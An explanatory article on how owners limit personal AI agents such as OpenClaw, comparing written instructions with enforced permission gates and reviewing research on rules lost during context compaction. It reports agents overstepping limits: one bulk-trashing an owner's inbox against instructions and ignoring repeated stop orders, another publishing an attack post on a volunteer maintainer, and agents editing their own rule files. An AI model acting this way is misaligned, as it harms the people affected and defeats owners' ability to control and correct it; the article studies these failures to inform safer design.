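# Written instructions and enforced permissions: two ways to hold a personal AI agent to its owner's limits

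## Personal agents, owner limits and the inbox case of February 2026

A personal agent is an AI model running inside software that lets it act on one person's mail, messages, files and accounts. The owner is the person it acts for. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, a personal agent can send a reply or empty a folder itself. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case where this went well. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, had an agent get his clothes picked up for dry-cleaning. It arranged the pickup with the cleaner by email, checked a doorbell camera to confirm that someone had come, and then notified him.

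Software with that kind of reach needs limits. A limit is something the owner has said the agent must not do, or must not do without asking. An agent oversteps when it acts outside what its owner authorised, whether or not any harm follows. An owner can set a limit by writing an instruction for the model to read, or by having a program check each action before it runs. Both methods may start from the same wish, and an observer may see no difference between them for weeks.

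### The loop

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (PC Gamer). The owner installs it on their own computer and talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analysed a February 2026 version to learn what traces it leaves for forensic investigators. They found that its central component is the gateway, an always-on process that passes incoming messages to the agent and gives it a place to run operations, from shell commands to control of a web browser. The language model typically runs on its provider's servers.

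The harness is the ordinary program around the model. Suppose the owner writes, "Find last month's newsletters and archive them." The harness assembles the text the model will read, which includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. In OpenClaw, some of the standing instructions come from plain text files on the owner's disk.

The model takes in this text and produces either an answer or text containing a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run an operation, such as a mail search that returns at most twenty results. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model. The model's next tool call may archive those messages or fetch twenty more. The loop stops when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

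The model never accesses the mailbox directly. It writes requests, and a conventional program carries them out. The model carries over nothing from one pass to the next except what the harness gives it again. Longer-term memory works in a similar way. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain files, and the model "remembers" only what has been saved to disk.

Cleaning out a mailbox can take dozens of passes, and a limit has to hold on every one. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system that is 95% accurate on each step becomes chaotic over a twenty-step workflow. If the errors were independent, only about 36% of such runs would finish without an error.

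The context window is the text a model can read when it decides its next step. Its maximum size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and both the emails an agent reads and its chat with the user take up room. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on agents that clean up mail, using a mailbox of 460 messages that totaled roughly 157,000 tokens, or about 340 per message. Other experiments in the paper assume a window of 128,000 tokens. An agent with a window of that size would run out of space before it finished reading the mailbox.

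When the context window fills up, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a short summary. The summary usually preserves the task and the state of the work, but a condition that the owner attached to the task survives only if it appears in the summary or elsewhere in the remaining context.

### Where a limit sits

A prompt-level instruction is a limit stated in text that the model reads. The owner may type it in the chat, or it may be in a system message (the standing instructions that come before the conversation), a file describing the agent's persona, or a memory file. The text lasts longer in some of these places than in others, but in all of them the limit can work only by influencing what the model writes next. The instruction has to be in the context when the model decides what to do, and the model then has to comply with it. In the mailbox that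 Wang and colleagues built, the user's instruction was the only thing protecting the mail, because the delete tool ran whenever the model called it, with no approval step.

Tool-level enforcement is a limit that software outside the model applies regardless of what the model decides. The software is often a permission gate, a check in the harness that allows a tool call, blocks it, or holds it until the owner answers. The mail service can also enforce the limit, for example by refusing a deletion because the agent's account lacks the right to delete. The gate doesn't depend on the owner's written instruction, so it still holds the call if compaction drops that instruction.

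An owner can give an agent the limit "delete nothing until I approve it" as a prompt-level instruction, which is a line in the conversation. With tool-level enforcement, the limit is a rule in the harness, which suspends every deletion and sends the owner an approval request. Gruber and Hilgert describe a mechanism of this second kind in OpenClaw, an "Execution Approval Manager" that keeps high-risk tool calls pending until someone explicitly authorises them.

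However, software can enforce a limit only if a program can recognise when it is broken. A deletion is fairly easy to recognise, but a breach of "Don't write anything to my sister that she would find cold" is not. For limits like that, the owner may have only the model's judgement to rely on, so written instructions are not just a lazy version of enforced ones. The trouble starts when an owner relies on a written instruction to prevent something that software could have blocked.

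### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to act as people intend. On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone. The post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and a speaker discussed the case on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

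Yue ran the agent on a Mac mini. It had managed a small "toy" inbox well for weeks, and she later wrote that this had made her overconfident. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she pointed it at her real inbox. By her own account, reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), she told the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to".

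She posted screenshots of what came next, which Willison's page describes in words. The agent's side of the chat is mostly shell commands. One searches the inbox, twenty messages at a time. Another opens with a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores: "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". It exempts messages already on a "keep list". In other comments, the agent writes that it will get all the remaining old mail "and nuke it", and will keep looping "until we clear everything old".

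At 6:00 in the evening, Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. (Tom's Hardware counts two orders to stop, but the description of the screenshots has three.) None of her messages was just the word "stop", which OpenClaw treats as a built-in command, as readers pointed out to her.

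Yue eventually went to the computer to stop the agent. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* gives the exchange that followed. Yue told the agent that it had been deleting mail without her approval, and that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", the Mac mini. She asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It admitted that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without first showing her a plan, apologised, and said it had now written her requirement into a file named MEMORY.md as a "hard rule".

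How much mail was affected is uncertain. "Hundreds" comes from the agent's own description of its run, not from a count. TechBriefly (2026) attributes a figure of more than 200 to Yue's post, and Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, from a Finnish news site, gives the same number, but the posts that Willison and Hindustan Times reproduce contain no number. Goldman wrote that the agents deleted the entire inbox, and Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, said the same on stage in Barcelona. However, the keep list and cut-off date in the agent's commands suggest that some mail was spared. "Deleted" is also slightly imprecise, since archived mail stays in the account and mail services generally hold trashed mail for a while before erasing it.

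### What the screenshots leave open

Nearly everything public about the case comes from Yue, so the outlets repeating her thread don't independently confirm her account. Krebs on Security (2026) bases its account on her thread and screenshots. The entry in an international incident database, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), has a summary labeled as AI-generated. Yue had little obvious reason to invent a story that makes her look bad, though one reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article suspected a publicity stunt. When asked on X whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose, she answered, "Rookie mistake tbh."

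If the screenshots are genuine, they show that the agent issued commands to trash mail in bulk, continued after Yue objected, and later produced text admitting a breach. They do not show what was in the model's context when it wrote the first of those commands. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which passes on a report by TechCrunch, presents this explanation as her belief, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* states it as fact.

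Her explanation is plausible. It accounts for the agent's good behaviour on a small inbox and its failure on a big one. It also fits the comments in the commands, which describe the job as clearing out old mail and don't mention a list of suggestions awaiting her answer. When Wang and colleagues staged a similar clean-up with a different mailbox, the agent deleted mail without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. This shows that the mechanism can produce such a failure, but it doesn't test whether it did so in her case.

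The agent's reply, "Yes, I remember," is poor evidence for or against Yue's account that the rule had vanished. Her question repeated her instruction not to act until she approved, so the rule was in the model's context when it composed its answer, whatever had happened to it earlier. A model can produce that reply from the question alone.

Leftover instructions to be proactive could also explain the agent's behavior. When someone on X suggested this, Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find in the instruction files beforehand, but that she might have missed something and had not yet worked that part out. Tom's Hardware notes that text in OpenClaw's memory file effectively survives compaction, and the same is presumably true of the other files from which the harness builds the standing instructions. Yue's restriction was only in the chat, so compaction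 could have removed it while keeping a leftover line that told the agent to be proactive.

Another possibility is that the rule stayed in the context and the model carried the earlier job over. The agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts, presumably with her permission, and she asked it to check this inbox "too". A model that treated the two tasks as one might clear "everything old" from the new inbox despite her restriction. No one has published evidence for this explanation, but the screenshots fit it about as well as they fit a lost instruction.

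A session log would help test Yue's explanation. In the installation that Gruber and Hilgert examined, OpenClaw wrote a transcript of every session to disk, including each tool call's arguments and result. The transcript also marks where the harness compacted the conversation and, for some models, includes a summary of the model's reasoning. Deleting a session only renames the file. Yue's Mac mini therefore probably held a record showing whether a compaction occurred between her instruction and the first trashed message. That record would still be incomplete, because OpenClaw does not store the exact context it assembles for each call to the model. Yue does not appear to have published the log, and no independent check of her explanation seems to exist.

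It is much clearer where Yue put her rule than why it failed. By her own account, it was a prompt-level instruction, a sentence in a chat. Verkkouutiset wrote that OpenClaw, unlike other agents, does not require human approval for what it does. That is too simple, since Gruber and Hilgert found an approval manager in its code, but whatever checks Yue's installation had did not stop these commands while she was typing her objections. The harness ran them and, according to the agent's own report, the mail service accepted them, so it is unclear which part of the system, if any, her instruction bound. The agent's remedy was a "hard rule" in MEMORY.md, which is also text for the model to read.

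## Limits written in chat, persona and memory files

OpenClaw keeps its instruction files in one folder on the owner's computer, called the workspace. Yue's agent saved its "hard rule" there, in MEMORY.md. Three other files in the folder can hold limits, and they differ in purpose and in when the model reads them.

### The files and when they load

*Agent workspace*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, gives the purpose of each file. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and the developers recommend it for rules and priorities. SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. USER.md describes the owner, including preferences, relationships and current projects. MEMORY.md is for facts and decisions that should outlast one conversation, while day-to-day notes go into separate dated files.

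The harness copies these files into the system message, ahead of anything the owner types. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, this happens on the first turn of a new session (one continuous conversation with its own history). According to VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the project's maintainers, the harness reloads the files from disk on every turn. Either way, the text goes to the model with every request, and compaction does not change it. If *Agent runtime* is correct, a rule added mid-session may not reach the system message until the next session begins.

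The harness also trims long files. By default it inserts at most 20,000 characters of any one file and 60,000 in total, with a separate cap of 4,000 for USER.md. VelvetShark's older guide puts the total at 150,000. In an example from that guide, the model received about 21,000 characters of a 54,000-character file. A limit in the omitted part would have had no effect unless the agent opened the file. If AGENTS.md is missing, the harness inserts a line noting its absence and runs without the rules.

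The list of files the harness loads also changes between versions. VelvetShark includes TOOLS.md, a file for notes on tools, but the current documentation no longer lists it and puts such notes in a section of AGENTS.md. An owner who kept a limit in TOOLS.md would have to check that it still reaches the model.

Limits written in MEMORY.md have the most gaps in coverage. The file belongs only in the main session, the owner's private chat with the agent, because it may contain personal information that should not leak into a group chat. Any limit stored there is therefore missing from group chats too. Sub-agents, separate sessions that the main agent can start to handle part of a job, don't receive MEMORY.md either. Sources differ on which files they do receive. VelvetShark lists only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, while *OpenClaw context engineering*, a third-party technical note, adds SOUL.md, USER.md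 and a file with the agent's name. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, sub-agents also get a shorter system message without the section on recalling memories, which presumably makes them less likely to look a rule up. If an agent handed half of a mailbox to a sub-agent, a rule in MEMORY.md would cover only the half the main agent kept, unless the main agent repeated the rule in the handover.

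| File | Purpose | In group chats | For sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules | Loaded | Loaded |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Loaded | Accounts differ |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and relationships | Loaded | Accounts differ |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Missing | Missing |

The owner can edit any of these files in a text editor or in OpenClaw's control panel. The agent can edit them too, including the limits written in them, with the same tools it uses on other files. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* template includes instructions for the agent to update AGENTS.md after learning a lesson, to write down mistakes, and to edit MEMORY.md freely in private sessions.

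### Chat, loaded file, searched memory

A rule typed in chat takes effect at once and can be as specific as the owner likes, but it's the least durable kind because compaction can drop it and a new session starts without it. A rule in AGENTS.md avoids both problems but takes up some space in every request. OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, which explains how to give an agent lasting responsibilities, warns owners not to assume that the agent will remember verbal instructions and advises them to put everything in the file.

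A rule can also end up in a file that the agent has to search. Suppose an owner types, "Remember, never write to my landlord without asking." The default AGENTS.md tells the agent to record such requests in that day's notes or in "the relevant file". The harness usually loads today's and yesterday's notes, so a rule saved in the day's notes usually stays in view through the next day. A week later, the model sees the rule only if it searches and the search returns the right note. It has little reason to search when drafting a letter to the landlord, because nothing in view indicates that the rule exists.

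VelvetShark's remedy is a line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to search its memory before acting, so a rule the agent must search for depends on one already loaded into its context. The search can also miss relevant notes. The guide's example is an optional search engine that matches only keywords in its default mode, so a query about "the API pricing decision" would not find a note reading "we chose the $29/month tier".

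Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the mailbox experiment, found the same problem with a safety checklist in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a safety analysis of OpenClaw. They installed the checklist as a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. The checklist made little difference when it was only available in the workspace, because the agent did not open it unprompted. They had to load it at the start of each session for it to work.

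### Why a written rule does not bind

Wherever the owner stores a rule, the model weighs it against everything else in its input, including the owner's request, emails and the results of earlier tool calls. Model developers generally train their models to give system messages considerable weight, so a rule in AGENTS.md will usually have considerable influence on what the model does. But no part of the harness checks tool calls against AGENTS.md.

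OpenClaw's vocabulary can obscure this. Its developers recommend standing orders that include "approval gates", which sound like the permission gates described earlier. One sample reads, "All posts require owner review for first 30 days, then standing approval". This is a sentence in AGENTS.md, so the model has to work out whether thirty days have passed and, if not, hold the post back. Elsewhere the developers say more explicitly that the tools section of AGENTS.md is guidance and does not control which tools exist, so writing "you have no delete tool" there would not take one away. For "hard enforcement", they point owners to tool policies, command approvals, isolated environments and lists of permitted contacts.

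The weighing is easiest to see when two instructions conflict. Suppose AGENTS.md contains "Be proactive: keep my inbox under control" and, further down, "Confirm first before you delete or send anything." OpenClaw sends the agent a heartbeat, an automatic message prompting it to look for things to do, every thirty minutes by default. On one heartbeat, the agent finds 300 old newsletters. It could list them and ask the owner. It could archive them all, since archiving is neither deleting nor sending. Or it could trash them, treating the owner's "yes, clear those out" about last month's newsletters as confirmation for these too.

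The harness has no rule for which of the two lines takes precedence, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs them. That can vary with their wording and specificity, the recent conversation and the model's training. With the same files, the agent may ask the owner first on one run and empty the inbox on the next. There appears to be no published test of which line models usually follow. The owner can make the limit more likely to hold by writing the precedence down, for example "Being proactive never includes deleting, archiving or sending." This removes the ambiguity about archiving, but the new line is still only more text for the model to weigh.

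Conflicts like this can arise even when the owner is careful. The default AGENTS.md allows the agent to "commit and push your own changes" without asking, but requires it to ask before doing "anything that leaves the machine". Pushing copies changes to a remote server, so both rules apply. Most people would read the narrower rule as an exception to the broader one, and a model probably would too, but nothing guarantees that it will.

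Two other lines in the template are closer to Yue's case. One forbids destructive commands without asking, and the other recommends moving files to the trash over erasing them, because "recoverable beats gone forever". A model could infer that trashing is not destructive and so needs no permission. Yue's February installation may have had different wording, but the template shows why her search for "be proactive" lines could not guarantee much. A model could also read a line about safety as permitting bulk trashing.

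The template ends its list of prohibitions with "When in doubt, ask," which helps only when the model treats a case as doubtful. Yue's agent ran commands whose comments include the phrase "nuclear option" and contain no sign of doubt.

### The "hard rule" in MEMORY.md

According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the rule that Yue's agent saved required it to show its plan and get explicit approval before executing it. VelvetShark adds that the rule also prohibited autonomous bulk operations. The agent told her, "It won't happen again."

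The rule improves on the sentence she had typed. It will be in the system message of every later private session, so compaction can't remove it. It also covers any bulk operation, while her sentence covered only one inbox on one day.

Wang, Tu and colleagues provide some evidence that text of this kind works. They connected OpenClaw to a live Gmail account, a payment service in test mode and local files, and gave it requests in 12 scenarios where a hasty action would do harm, such as permanently deleting recent mail or refunding every recent charge. They counted any refusal, question or delay as safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nothing added to the files, the agent went ahead without asking in 26.7% of runs. Principles in AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on external systems, cut this to 13.3%. Facts in MEMORY.md, such as a note that permanently deleted email can't be recovered,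 cut it to 8.3%, and the preloaded checklist cut it to 1.7%.

Five runs of each scenario make 60 runs per condition, so those percentages correspond to 16, 8, 5 and 1 runs. The difference between eight and five is too small to show that either file works better, but the drop from sixteen is encouraging. The effect weakened when the researchers planted misleading content in the agent's own files. The agent then went ahead in about 88% of runs with no defence, 60% with the AGENTS.md principles, 50% with the MEMORY.md facts and 30% with the checklist. They suggest that the checklist did best because it has the model examine an action just before taking it. The checklist is still text that the model reads and applies to itself, and they class all three defences as prompt-level.

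So the hard rule probably made a repeat less likely, but the agent had no basis for promising that it wouldn't happen again. VelvetShark's comment that "the agent fixed itself" is too generous, because the same model still has to recognise a clean-up as a bulk operation and decide whether an earlier "yes" counts as approval. The rule is also absent from group chats and sub-agents, and AGENTS.md would have been a better place for it there. The agent can also edit the rule. Its default instructions are to review MEMORY.md every few days and remove outdated entries, and a rule about an inbox clean-up that finished weeks ago could look outdated.

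An owner could respond by telling the agent to wait for approval before it edits these files. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested such an instruction, and the share of tampering attempts that changed a file fell from an average of 87% to 5% across four models. Legitimate updates, such as recording a contact's details, fell almost as far, from 100% to 13.2% or less. They conclude that the instruction effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn. That may be an overstatement, because an owner who approves an update would presumably still get it, though they would be asked each time. The result also counts in favour of written limits, since the instruction alone stopped all tampering in two of the four models, though Sonnet 4.5 let through 16.8% of attempts.

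### A persona file and a public attack

In February 2026, a different OpenClaw agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In his first post on the case, which Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes, he explains that the project was struggling with a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. It had therefore begun to require a human in the loop who could show they understood any new code.

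The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a minor performance improvement in answer to a request that the project had labelled suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims that he disputed, according to the entry dated 11 February in the AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* listing.

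The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh, in a later post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces part of their statement and the SOUL.md file they disclosed. The operator described the project as a social experiment in whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent told them about the negative reaction, they wrote, "you should act more professional".

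The SOUL.md file opens by describing the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". It continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." Other lines encourage strong opinions, calling things out and championing free speech. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file also sets a limit, "Don't be an asshole", then bans leaking private matters and calls everything else "fair game". Most people would say that a post attacking a volunteer by name broke that rule. But the limit was one short line among many that encouraged confrontation, and a model could treat the post as pushing back against unfair treatment.

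It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that look human, but according to Shambaugh the default SOUL.md includes instructions for the agent to revise the file. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had been added or changed. The file's requirement that the agent tell its user about any edits was itself a written instruction.

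The file may also not be genuine. The operator is anonymous and, as Shambaugh notes, could have made the whole thing up. The only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent published a matching copy of the file, without the last several lines, but the operator could have arranged that too. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved. He points to the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity, in which it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. One reader, commenting under his post, thought the attack differed too much from the agent's usual tone and suspected that a human was role-playing through the agent.

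Most plausibly, the persona file made a hostile reply more likely, and the operator's chat messages left no one to catch it. The default AGENTS.md lists public posts among the things to ask about first, but an owner's later chat message can override a line like that, and "dont ask me" removed the step at which a person might have read the post. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* states in a heading that the persona file "drove" the agent's aggression. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because no one has published a comparison in which the same agent, with a milder file, received the same rejection.

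### What written limits do well

The operator could have made the agent gentler by the same method. An owner can write a limit in one sentence and revise it as soon as it turns out badly. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, a research group that runs several such agents, describes the workspace files as giving a model identity, memory and capabilities "without hard-coding any of it". Because nothing is hard-coded, the files cannot enforce anything, but someone who has never written a program can use them to shape an agent.

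Written limits also cover situations no one listed. An agent with broad access to a computer might delete an email through a shell command, a mail program or a web browser. A software check has to recognise each route, but "Don't delete my mail" applies to all of them, including any the owner has never heard of. The default AGENTS.md tells the agent to ask about anything it is uncertain of, which no programmer could spell out in advance.

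Some limits depend on the model's judgement, like the one about cold messages to a sister. Another is in the default AGENTS.md, where the agent is advised not to send anything to a group chat that it wouldn't send "in a real group chat with friends". Other limits look like matters of judgement only because they are listed with ones that are. In a sample standing order for handling finances, the developers tell the agent to flag "unusual items" and to send an immediate alert about any single item over $500. Deciding what is unusual takes judgement, but a few lines of code could apply the $500 rule every time. An owner who copies the sample into AGENTS.md leaves both to the model.

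## How a limit is lost when the conversation is summarised

Compaction leaves OpenClaw's instruction files unchanged, but it can remove a limit that the owner typed only in chat. Yue believed this had happened to hers.

### From a full window to a short summary

Compaction starts when the conversation has nearly filled the model's context window, the most text it can take in. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets the threshold at 90% of the window by default. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives 90% to 95% as the usual range for coding agents. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction*, the harness also compacts when a request fails because the input is too long, then retries the request. Automatic compaction is on by default, so the owner usually doesn't choose the moment. A search that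 returns a batch of long emails can trigger it in the middle of a job.

Just before compacting the conversation, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files. The agent can save a limit this way, but only if the model treats it as important.

The harness then sends the older conversation to a model to be summarised. In OpenClaw, the agent's own model writes the summary unless the owner names a different model in the settings, which OpenClaw recommends for owners whose agent runs on a small local model. Wang and colleagues reproduce OpenClaw's prompt, which tells the summariser to fill in fixed headings such as the goal, progress, key decisions and next steps. Under "Constraints & Preferences", the summariser should list any that the user mentioned. The prompt therefore covers the owner's limits, but it also tells the summariser to keep each section concise.

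Finally, the harness assembles a new context. It keeps the system message and the most recent messages word for word. The summary replaces everything older, including the owner's first request, the emails the agent has read and its earlier replies. The older text stays in the session transcript on disk, but the model sees only the shortened version. If the summary leaves out a sentence, the model has no sign that it is missing, and nothing prompts it to look for it.

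In Wang and colleagues' tests, histories of about 100,000 tokens shrank 182-fold on average, to summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. The length of the summary hardly depended on the length of the history. With OpenClaw's prompt, one model wrote 533 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 631 tokens about one ten times as long. A one-line limit in the longer history therefore has to fit into almost the same space alongside ten times as much material. In sessions with many tool calls, the model and prompt that did best on the shorter histories kept about 90% of the rules there, but 36% in the longer ones.

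### Why a prohibition drops out

A summariser tries to record what the agent needs to continue, such as the goal, the folders already searched and the next step. A prohibition may be left out because it often dates from the start of the conversation and doesn't describe anything the agent has to do next. Salle and colleagues suggest that rules are "not necessarily needed to continue, only to continue correctly".

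Prohibitions are also hard to reconstruct. If the summary leaves out which newsletters the agent has archived, the agent can look in the archive. A limit the agent has obeyed leaves no such evidence. An inbox from which nothing has been deleted looks the same whether the owner forbade deletions or never mentioned them.

Salle and colleagues found this pattern in real sessions between people and coding agents. They took 44 sessions that had gone through compaction and used a language model to pick out 269 user instructions that still applied at that point. A second pass checked whether the next summary conveyed each one. The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall. They lost 6.2% of those about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An owner's limits on a personal agent mostly belong to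 the last two groups. "Ask before you send" describes how to work, and "don't touch my archive" describes what to leave alone. When the researchers repeated the check with another company's model, the overall loss was 24.5%, and instructions about what to build were again lost least often.

The losses build up over a long job, because the summariser works from the previous summary and can't restore what that one left out. To measure this, Salle and colleagues used a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules, stated once in the first message: no copying, no internet access, and original work only. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the fifteenth 2.41, even though the summariser had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist.

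GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and 80% of its summaries contained none of them. GPT-5.4 left out an average of 1.76, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never lost all three. A language model judged which rules each summary kept, and one of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand. When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

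### What agents do once the rule is gone

Losing a rule does harm only if the agent behaves differently without it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents do. Each session begins with a rule, continues with unrelated work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. The harness compacts the conversation before that last request. In one task, the rule forbids email to anyone outside the company, and the last request is to send something to an outside address. A program then checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient at the wrong domain. The tool calls never ran, so nothing was sent or deleted.

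Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, three times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. No model broke the rule when the full conversation was in view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. With no rule at all, they took the forbidden action in 47%, so compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rule's effect. The violation rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Each model's rate is based on only 27 sessions, but in a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised the rate by an average of 37 percentage points (confidence interval 31 to 43).

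A language model also judged whether each summary still conveyed the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions whose summaries were judged to convey it, and in 38% of the other 315. These counts include sessions in which Chen tested whether text planted by an outsider can make a summariser omit a rule.

This comparison alone can't prove that the missing text caused the violations, because a model that writes careful summaries may also act carefully. Chen therefore edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when given a summary without it, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. That is strong evidence that the missing text matters, at least for this model.

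Chen also gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, saw no violations, and concluded that length was not the cause. That conclusion is too broad for a personal agent, whose history can be much longer. Wang and colleagues put a rule at the start of uncompacted histories of about 100,000 tokens, then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it. The model chose correctly in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 46% to 51% when there was no rule. When the rule came directly after a summary, the model chose correctly in more than 93% of cases. A rule can therefore lose much of its effect just by being far back in the history, so never compacting would not fully protect it.

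### The summariser, the kind of rule and where it sits

Chen had three models write summaries for one another, to separate the effect of the summariser from that of the agent. The table shows the share of sessions in which the agent broke the rule. Each figure is based on 15 sessions.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
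| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looks very reliable with its own summaries, but with DeepSeek's it broke the rule in about half of the sessions. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not. The table supports the claim about the summariser better than the claim about the agent, since with DeepSeek's summaries Claude broke the rule in a third of sessions and DeepSeek in nearly all of them. Still, the summariser clearly matters a great deal, and an OpenClaw owner can change it without changing the agent. It is harder to say which model to choose, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did poorly here, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept more rules than the two OpenAI models in Salle and colleagues' tests.

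The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Five of Chen's tasks involve ordinary, helpful actions that only the organisation's rule forbids, such as spending more than $100 or writing an email in a language other than English. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 points. The other four involve actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing someone's social security number, and violations rose by 6 points. Most of an owner's limits resemble the first group. Models don't generally refuse to trash newsletters or write to a landlord, so little else stops the agent once the owner's instruction is lost.

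Chen also tested the same rule in different parts of the agent's context. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was the result of a tool call. The memory entries in this test were part of the conversation that the harness compacts. OpenClaw instead loads MEMORY.md into the system message, so compaction should not increase violations of a limit stored there. A note that the agent finds by searching its memory comes back as a tool result, and the next compaction can remove it.

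The 30% figure depends on how long a summary the harness allows. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main test used a tight limit, and its results are close to those at 15 words. An owner whose harness writes longer summaries might expect fewer violations after one compaction, though Chen also found that violations rose to 78% after four consecutive compactions.

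### Why real sessions show a weaker effect

Salle and colleagues also checked whether coding agents later broke the instructions that the summaries had dropped. Agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summaries had kept (19%). The difference has a p-value of 0.28, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 28% of the time if dropping an instruction had no effect.

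Their benchmark runs gave a similar result. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases and a kept one in 3 of 1,040, a difference that could also be chance. Lost rules can hardly explain Claude Opus 4.6's violations, since in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction. The researchers do not claim that dropped rules cause violations.

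Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how often the forbidden action comes up. Chen's sessions always end with a request for that action, whereas half of the instructions dropped in the real sessions never became relevant again. The agents in the real sessions could also consult code files, which may have reminded them of some of what the summary left out, while Chen's agents had only the summary and the request.

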